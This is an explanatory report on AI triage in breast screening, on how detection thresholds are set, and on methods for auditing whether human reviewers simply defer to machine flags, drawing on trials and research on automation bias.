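Breast screening is unusual because many missed cancers eventually come to light. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next screen is due. Researchers can find these cases in medical registries and use them to measure how a threshold affects missed cancers. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every scan, although the vast majority of women screened don't have cancer. Several trials have let AI decide which scans need less attention.

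The largest randomised trial is MASAI, which assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists could see the scores and, on higher-scoring scans, marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false, but they made the final decision.

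In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues sorted about the first 40,000 women in the AI group by score. They assumed that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour, which makes it possible to calculate the reading time per detected cancer.

| AI score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer |
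|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | About 100 hours |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | About half an hour |

Under the review rule, a second reading is easiest to justify at score 10. Even a first reading is open to question at scores 1 to 7, though MASAI kept it.

Radiologists with AI support found more cancers while doing 44.2% fewer readings, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, with almost no change in false positives. Part of the increase was in cancers that had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, and some of these might never have harmed the patient.

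*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results on missed cancers. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while both groups had the same rate of correct all-clears. The difference in interval cancers could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial narrowly met its standard. It took place at a single reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists and one AI product, so other programmes may get different results.

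The German PRAIM study gives a better idea of how many cancers fall below a low threshold. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed more than 460,000 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of scans as normal, but radiologists read them anyway and found 45 cancers among those 262,055 scans. When the researchers simulated leaving them unread, recalls fell by 15% and detection in the AI group was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything.

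The simulation can't count cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. PRAIM was also not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for scans already tagged normal. The researchers adjusted for this. Among scans tagged normal, radiologists found cancer about half as often when at least one of them used the AI viewer as when neither did. The tag may have made them less alert, but with so few cancers and no randomisation, the difference could have other causes.

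A Spanish trial, AITIC, tested full exclusion on 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, software declared low-risk scans normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every scan also went through standard double reading, which protected the women and showed how radiologists judged the scans the AI would have excluded. This largely avoids the selective labels problem. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. The strategy also recalled 14.8% more women, which failed the trial's standard for recalls. The increase came from ordinary digital mammograms, while recalls stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a form of 3D imaging.

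Other trials use AI as one of the two readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, AI with one radiologist and AI alone each found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. A UK trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing whether AI can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

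How much reading an AI can save depends on how many missed cancers a screening programme will accept. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes an early system that could exclude 17% of the workload, but would also exclude 1% of the scans with cancer. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses newer Norwegian data in which triage could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. These figures don't establish which trade-off a health service should choose.

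### Who sets the threshold?

The vendor often sets the threshold first. NeoFace, a live facial recognition system from the Japanese company NEC, has a default match threshold of 0.6, and ID Tech reports that London's Metropolitan Police used that setting. It took an independent test to show that the default was defensible. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at that setting. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, about one person in 6,000 would set off a false match, according to Computer Weekly, so police scanning a crowd of 60,000 should expect about ten false matches.

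In other systems, the operator chooses the threshold. According to HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup*, a team in California planned to use an AI tool called Mirai to pick women for same-day diagnosis. The team first analysed more than 114,000 old mammograms to find a threshold that would catch enough high-risk women without overwhelming the clinic. In use, the tool flagged 12.7% of women. Letting the clinic's capacity set the threshold is reasonable when a flag only moves someone up the queue. It would be much harder to defend if nobody read the unflagged scans.

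Professional bodies and regulators can also set the balance, or at least limit it. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that guidelines could define when AI-supported reading may replace human double reading. The MASAI researchers set a similar limit on extra misses. They stated that they would tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers and published the result against that figure.

Santoro, who wants the military to set this balance in advance, argues in his Modern War Institute article that engineers, procurement officers and senior leaders should each answer for their part in the choice. Armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to these people. Someone who set a threshold after proper testing would then be judged differently from someone who ignored a known fault.

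In September 2024, British police leaders learned that the software for searching faces in the Police National Database was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the council reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. DESIblitz reports that the share of searches producing a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. These figures count true and false matches together, so they don't show how many useful leads the police had lost.

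A higher threshold isn't always fairer. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) explains that lowering the threshold raises the risk of false positives but may reduce bias in correct identifications. The fairest setting therefore depends on whether one compares the people wrongly matched or the wanted people missed.

In the database case, police forces could see which leads they had lost and could complain. People whom the software wrongly suggested as suspects may never have known. The deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Deciding the balance in advance is therefore not enough if only the people who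 benefit from more flags can reopen the decision.

In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced an independent watchdog for police use of such technology. To judge whether a force has struck a fair balance, the watchdog would need to know the force's threshold, the errors it produces for each group, and the reasons for any change.

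## How can you tell whether a flag has become the decision?

The threshold determines which cases people review. An organisation's procedures usually require a person to decide those cases, but to check whether that happens, an auditor has to look at what reviewers do. The usual measure is the override rate, the share of flags on which reviewers decide against the detector. It is easy to calculate but can be very misleading.

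### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 flags and overrule 50 of them, all correctly.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the detector | 95% | 60% |
| False flags | 50 | 400 |
| False flags overruled | 50 | 50 |
| False flags acted on | 0 | 350 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |

Team A caught every error its detector made, while Team B acted on seven out of eight errors. An auditor can't tell the teams apart without knowing how often each detector is wrong. To find that out, someone has to investigate a sample of flags independently.

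A high override rate can also be a bad sign. If Team B overruled 400 flags at random, it would dismiss about 240 dangerous cases along with 160 harmless ones. Some real reviewers may do little better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which a minority beat the algorithm, possibly because they made better use of details it didn't have.

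Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because a reviewer who accepts a flag may have reached the same conclusion independently.

### Measuring the flag's influence

A better measure is how much the flag changes what people do:

influence = P(action if the case is flagged) − P(action if the same case is not flagged)

Suppose analysts refuse 95% of flagged transfers, so the override rate is 5%. That rate is the same whether they would have refused 90% of those transfers without the flag or only 15%, but the flag's influence is 5 percentage points in the first case and 80 in the second.

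The reviewer has to examine the case both with and without the flag. Otherwise the measure also includes the flag's effect on whether anyone opens the file, and getting the file opened is often the flag's purpose.

A flag's strong influence on reviewers is helpful when the flag is correct, so auditors should measure that influence separately for true and false flags. If reviewers act on 90% of falsely flagged cases but would have acted on only 10% of them without the flag, they are deferring to the flag when they most need their own judgement.

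Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without a flag, so auditors have to estimate its average influence across many cases. They can do this in four main ways.

### Withholding the flag at random

The most reliable method is to send every case to a reviewer but hide the flag in a random half of them. Any difference between the two halves in how often reviewers act is then due to either the flag or chance.

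Researchers have done this with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring formula that some American courts use. It estimates, from age and criminal history, the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit another crime if released. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation, and a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return or require cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out.

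*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported early results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated a score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The 1,891 cases split almost equally, and the judge released 705 people without cash bail in each group, which suggests that the scores had no influence.

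Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the Dane County decisions with the tool's recommendations. The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. In Utah, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed a similar trial with 9,855 cases, in which judges decided from written files without a hearing. The counts and percentages from the two trials show how often judges required bail or ordered detention:

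| Trial | Tool's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Cash bail | 43% | 52% | +8 points |
| Dane County | Release without bail | 15% | 11% | −3 points |
| Utah | Something stricter than release without bail | 85% | 84% | −1 point |
| Utah | Release without bail | 80% | 72% | −8 points |

In Dane County, the tool made the judge harsher in some cases and apparently more lenient in others, though the smaller shift could be chance. The two effects cancelled out, so they didn't show up in the total number of releases. Auditors should therefore calculate a tool's influence separately for each recommendation.

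In Utah, judges followed about 85% of the tool's stricter recommendations, but they made the same choice about as often without seeing the tool, so the high agreement alone doesn't show that they were rubber-stamping. The tool influenced judges more when it recommended release, although they still rejected most of those recommendations.

For the same reason, the finding in *Man and machine* that judges followed the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time doesn't show that the tool influenced them. The Dane County judge agreed with the PSA that often without seeing its recommendations.

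Seeing the tool's recommendations also didn't make that judge's decisions more accurate overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that automatically following the tool would generally have been worse, partly because that would have meant imposing bail on more people who would have caused no trouble if released.

A child-protection trial shows a subtler kind of influence. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. For 17 months, the software showed the scores for randomly selected households and hid them for the rest. Families that were reported again stayed in their original group. The trial covered 4,681 children.

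Teams that could see the scores investigated about as many families as teams that couldn't, and they didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children. But they chose different children, and hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. A broader index of harm fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, which was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Meeting notes suggest that the score summarised a family's history and left the team more time to discuss what had changed. An auditor who checked only whether workers followed high scores would have missed the scores' influence.

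Random withholding can still underestimate the detector's influence if reviewers learn to predict the hidden scores from the ones they see. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and Dane County data to examine how a trial's design can change the effect it measures. Withholding scores is also hard to justify when the detector is known to catch dangers that people miss. A hospital, for example, shouldn't hide reliable warnings of brain haemorrhages to find out how much its radiologists depend on them.

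### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

If an organisation can't withhold flags, it can compare cases that score just above and just below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a transfer that scores 0.801 is probably much like one that scores 0.799, but only the first gets a flag. If reviewers examine both kinds of case without knowing the exact scores, and act much more often on those just above the threshold, this suggests that the flag is the cause. The comparison measures the flag's influence only on borderline cases, and it works only if nothing else changes at the threshold.

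Kentucky's bail system shows why that condition matters. Court officers used a checklist to score arrested people from 0 to 24 and classed anyone with 14 or more as high risk. They described each case to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

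Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 of these cases. After the law took effect, people just below the high-risk cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people just above it. But before the law, the gap was 6.5 points. Judges could already hear whether someone was at moderate or high risk, and people just above the cut-off were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves about 6.2 points for the recommendation, roughly half of what the later gap alone would suggest.

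That is still a large effect, since only 16% of people just above the cut-off avoided money bail. Albright suggests that the recommendation made leniency safer for judges, who could share the blame if someone they released committed a crime. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used data on more than a million Kentucky criminal cases and found that the 2011 law significantly changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in releases. The changes then faded as judges "returned to their previous habits". An audit soon after the law took effect would therefore have overstated its lasting influence.

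A flag's influence can also rise temporarily. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Influence also varies between people: the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reports that some judges follow risk tools most of the time and others only rarely. Auditors should therefore repeat the measurement and examine each reviewer's results, because an average can hide a few reviewers who accept almost everything.

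### Planting false flags

Auditors can attach false flags to cases they know are harmless and test whether reviewers catch the errors. If reviewers act on 45 of 50 planted flags, they have caught only 10% of the errors. If they catch none of the 50, they probably catch fewer than about 6% of such errors in general. Auditors can also show the same cases without flags to other reviewers, to see how many they would act on anyway.

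The planted errors should resemble the detector's real mistakes, because reviewers may easily spot crude ones. The auditor must also keep any resulting action from affecting people, for instance by running old cases in a copy of the live system. Laboratory studies of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine over one's own judgement or other evidence, often plant errors similarly.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) considered it unethical to run such an experiment on real reports of child abuse, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had already created similar conditions. The county's tool gave call workers a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports to investigate. For children at the highest predicted risk of removal from home, it labelled investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval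 to dismiss the report.

The fault sometimes entered zeros for facts about a family's history, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

Workers investigated 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they had noticed some of the errors. They still investigated most of the mislabelled reports, though some of these investigations may have been justified, since a family just below the cut-off could also need a visit.

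Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports shown with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because the county accepted more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

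The tool also influenced workers when it was right. Before the county introduced it, workers investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. The county seems to have made no other relevant change at the time, but a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

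Allegheny's workers could look up the correct family records in the county's database and had experience deciding without a score, advantages that other reviewers may lack. A reviewer who sees only the detector's output would be much less likely to notice the same fault. Most of the errors were also small, so the study can't show how workers would respond to a detector that was often badly wrong.

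### Reviewing without seeing the flag

Another option is to have two people judge the same case, with only one able to see the flag. That person makes the real decision, so no case loses the benefit of the warning. If reviewers who see the flags act on 90% of 200 cases, and reviewers who don't see them recommend action on 55%, the flags' estimated influence is 35 percentage points.

The organisation should assign the two roles at random, so that stricter reviewers don't all end up in one group. It should also compare overall rates of action instead of counting disagreements, since two careful people will sometimes disagree even without a flag. Blind reviewers may be less careful if they know their answers have no effect.

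Hiding the score isn't enough if reviewers know that every case in the queue was flagged. The organisation must also mix in unflagged cases, as DWP does with benefit claims.

*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes another service that hid scores from staff during live work, in a trial of mental health outreach. Researchers selected 100 people at three levels of predicted risk and hid each person's risk level and ranking from the outreach team so that everyone would get the same attention. The trial was meant to test the outreach programme, but an auditor could hide scores in the same way to obtain judgements that the score hasn't influenced.

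### Signs in the records

Organisations can look for warning signs in their ordinary records before they run an experiment. If the evidence takes two minutes to read and reviewers typically confirm flags in ten seconds, they can't be reading it. Longer reviews are harder to interpret, because reviewers may spend the time looking for evidence that supports the flag. Logs of which documents reviewers opened help show whether they looked beyond the detector's output.

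Written reasons are more useful if they mention facts that the detector didn't have. A note that the analyst called the customer and saw a contract for a flat suggests independent work, while "high risk score" only repeats the flag. But people can write a reason after deciding to follow the machine. Requiring a reason only for overrides, as Kentucky did, makes agreeing slightly easier than overriding.

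Successful appeals show that reviewers acted on false flags, but a low number of them doesn't show that reviewers rarely do so. If a tenth of the 350 people wrongly affected by Team B appealed and 80% of them won, Team B would have only 28 reversals among the 950 flags it acted on, or about 3%. The number would be even lower if people didn't know a detector had flagged them, or if the official hearing the appeal also deferred to the flag.

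### A short test for auditors

An auditor could combine these methods as follows:

1. Take 400 flagged cases, mix them with unflagged ones, and hide the flag in a random half of the 400. Make sure reviewers examine every case. If hiding the flag would be dangerous, use a second, blind reviewer instead.
2. Add 100 old cases that are known to be harmless. Give a random 50 of them false flags, and make sure that no action on any of the 100 can take effect.
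3. Compare how often reviewers act with and without a visible flag, separately for the 400 flagged cases and the 100 harmless ones.
4. Check the results for individual reviewers and busy shifts. For each planted flag that reviewers acted on, look at the time they spent, the documents they opened and the reasons they gave.
5. Repeat the test some months later without announcing the date.

Suppose reviewers act on 90% of the 400 cases when they can see the flag and 60% when they can't. The flag's influence is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. An influence that large could be reasonable if the detector finds real dangers that people miss.

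Suppose they also act on 45 of the 50 harmless cases with false flags, but on only 5 of the 50 without flags. The flag's influence is then 80 percentage points in cases where it is wrong. In practice, the flag has become the decision for cases like these, though a court may apply a different test.

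## How well do people judge cases a machine has flagged?

An audit shows how one organisation's reviewers respond to flags, and experiments suggest what it is likely to find. In most experiments, people do better with a machine's help than without it. But they also follow many of its mistakes, and when the machine is more accurate than they are, they usually do worse with its help than it would have done alone.

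### The flight-simulator experiments

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

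The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Researchers call it an omission error when a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Following such an instruction is a commission error. Students made 3.92 of these errors on average, and nearly a quarter of students made all six.

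The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid is therefore worth using if every event matters equally, but not if the few events it misses are the ones that cause a crash.

Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design. But the volunteers were students doing coursework, and trained professionals might have checked their instruments more carefully.

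### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

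| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the radiologists did not read the same images without suggestions. The gap between correctly and wrongly labelled cases therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the damage from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the results can't be applied directly to tools in use.

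Other experiments do compare people's judgments with and without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes one in which 223 health professionals made less accurate diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study from July 2026 that used a commercial AI tool. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eye fixations on those images were also slightly fewer and shorter.

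The AI's false alarms did much less damage. On 14 healthy women's mammograms where the AI had wrongly marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and only 21% without it. This seems to contradict Dratsch and colleagues, but their simulated system supplied a complete answer, while the commercial tool marked regions and scored each from 0 to 100, displaying marks with scores as low as 10. A low score may have reassured readers about an area they would otherwise have found suspicious. With only ten readers, who always worked unaided first, the study isn't conclusive.

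In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in 7% of consultations an expert abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong one after seeing inaccurate advice. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

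### Risk scores and pretrial predictions

A risk score gives the reviewer a probability rather than an answer. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online and showed each one descriptions of 25 real defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a risk score from a model that Green and Chen had built to resemble those used in American courts.

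Because all the defendants had in fact been released, Green and Chen knew what each one had done. They scored every prediction as follows, with the outcome equal to 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

People without the risk score averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the risk score alone averaged 0.807. Showing people the score therefore closed about 59% of the gap between them and the score alone. People who saw the score also produced fewer false positives, meaning defendants rated at 50% risk or more who caused no trouble. The false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score, 14.8% for people with it, and 10.1% for the score alone. Only about a quarter of the people who saw the score outperformed it.

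When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its upward influence on their predictions was about 26% stronger for Black defendants than for white defendants. The model hadn't used race, but participants could see each defendant's race. So a detector that treats two groups alike can still lead to unequal decisions.

Green and Chen's participants were not judges and had only a few facts about each person. In the Dane County trial described earlier, the judge's decisions were generally better than the tool's recommendations would have been. Green and Chen's results apply most directly to reviewers who have little training and no information beyond what the machine used.

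### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI to people alone, and then to either people or AI alone, whichever did better. It measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that results from different tasks could be combined. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) reported a similar analysis of generative AI, such as chatbots, using 420 mostly newer papers.

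| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Better AI has not removed the loss. The 2026 figure for this loss uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers, so the exact figures may change.

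The 2024 analysis found that the outcome depended mainly on who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
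| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people make the final choice, their effect on accuracy depends entirely on their overrides:

accuracy together = AI's accuracy + useful overrides − harmful overrides

An override is useful if it replaces the AI's wrong answer with a right one, and harmful if it does the reverse. People made four more harmful overrides than useful ones for every 100 hotel reviews, but 17 more useful overrides than harmful ones for every 100 bird images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

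The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, although that gain could be due to chance. In creation tasks, a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most decision tasks, including most reviews of flagged cases, the person and the AI each work out a complete answer, and then the person chooses between them.

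A reviewer and a detector can divide the work if the reviewer does something the detector can't, such as calling the customer. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of the work. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, but the experiments that did so may have differed from the rest in other ways.

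Doctors using language models show the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In this trial, physicians lost more by failing to use good advice than by following bad advice. But physicians can also follow these models too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which a state-of-the-art model biased physicians' diagnoses even when it was wrong.

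### Why do reviewers follow wrong flags?

Some of the effect comes from wrong advice in general, whether people think it came from a machine or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate under either label. Researchers have proposed several more specific causes, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

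The best-documented cause is anchoring, in which a number on the screen pulls a person's estimate towards it. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 50%, and settles on 40%, the weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5, because the pathologist moved halfway toward it. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. In Green and Chen's experiment, a similar measure averaged 0.61.

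Giving advice about half the weight is reasonable if the advice is independent and roughly as good as one's own estimate, but it does harm when people give inaccurate advice as much weight as accurate advice. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a second study from 2019, tested whether people relied more on a risk score when it was more accurate. People did so in only one of ten comparisons.

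Reviewers may also look only for evidence that supports the flag. A study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers provides limited evidence of this. When pilots explained their decisions after a simulated flight, they tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there.

There is better evidence that people don't check. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was, and they usually believed the more reliable one, with no general preference for the computer. So the students in the simulator probably followed wrong instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges, not because they disbelieved them.

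People sometimes don't check a machine's output because checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people with favourable views of AI also corrected fewer. A bank adds similar work when it requires a manager's signature to release a flagged transfer but not to refuse one.

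Rarity may also make reviewers miss true flags. People searching images generally miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. At the strict threshold in the earlier example, only 6.5% of flags were correct. A reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 93.5% of the time but catch no real cases, so dismissing flags would seem safe in day-to-day work.

The mammography experiments can't show how large this effect is in routine use. Two-thirds of the cases in the eye-tracking study were cancers, whereas radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found about six cancers per 1,000 women. Readers who expect cancer in most images may be more alert than they are in routine screening, so reviewers in practice could do worse than these results suggest.

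*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a detector can therefore reduce its total errors while making each remaining error harder for reviewers to catch.

People could plausibly lose skills they stop using, but the evidence for this is weaker. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that pathologists who leave routine cell counts to AI may lose the skill they need to notice its errors, but gives no measurements of such a decline. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports similar worries about trainees, mostly from opinion pieces and surveys.

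One experiment suggests the opposite, at least in the short term. Green and Chen asked some people to make their own prediction before they saw each risk score. These initial predictions were better than those of people who never saw any scores, apparently because they had learned from the scores for earlier cases. The session covered only 40 cases, so it is weak evidence about what happens after years of relying on a machine. But it suggests that people may keep or even improve their skills if they continue to make their own judgements.

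A reviewer may also follow a flag for fear of blame. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives the example of a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means extra paperwork and, if the tool is right, possible liability for a delayed diagnosis. This argument about incentives does not measure how often reviewers follow flags for this reason.

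The court studies described earlier provide some indirect evidence. Judges moved towards the choice that was easier to defend, both just before elections and when Kentucky's recommendations gave them a justification for leniency.

### Which remedies work?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the results are mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis or in Green and Chen's experiment, where people saw which facts had raised or lowered each score. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but this was only an association. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice.

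Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) may explain the disagreement. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch. For example, a bank analyst can confirm in seconds that "the payee's account opened yesterday", but "unusual behaviour pattern" gives them nothing to check and may still make the flag more convincing.

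Showing the detector's confidence also had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis. To use such a figure well, reviewers have to know how much to trust both the machine and themselves, but participants in Green and Chen's first experiment judged both poorly. The more confident they were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the risk score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their cases. The displayed confidence may also be wrong, as Gitau notes that modern image-recognition models tend to be overconfident.

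Whether training helps depends on what it teaches. Skitka ran a second simulator experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Students given ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives. Those taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Telling students only that they must verify every directive made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each message or having a second person watch the instruments. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

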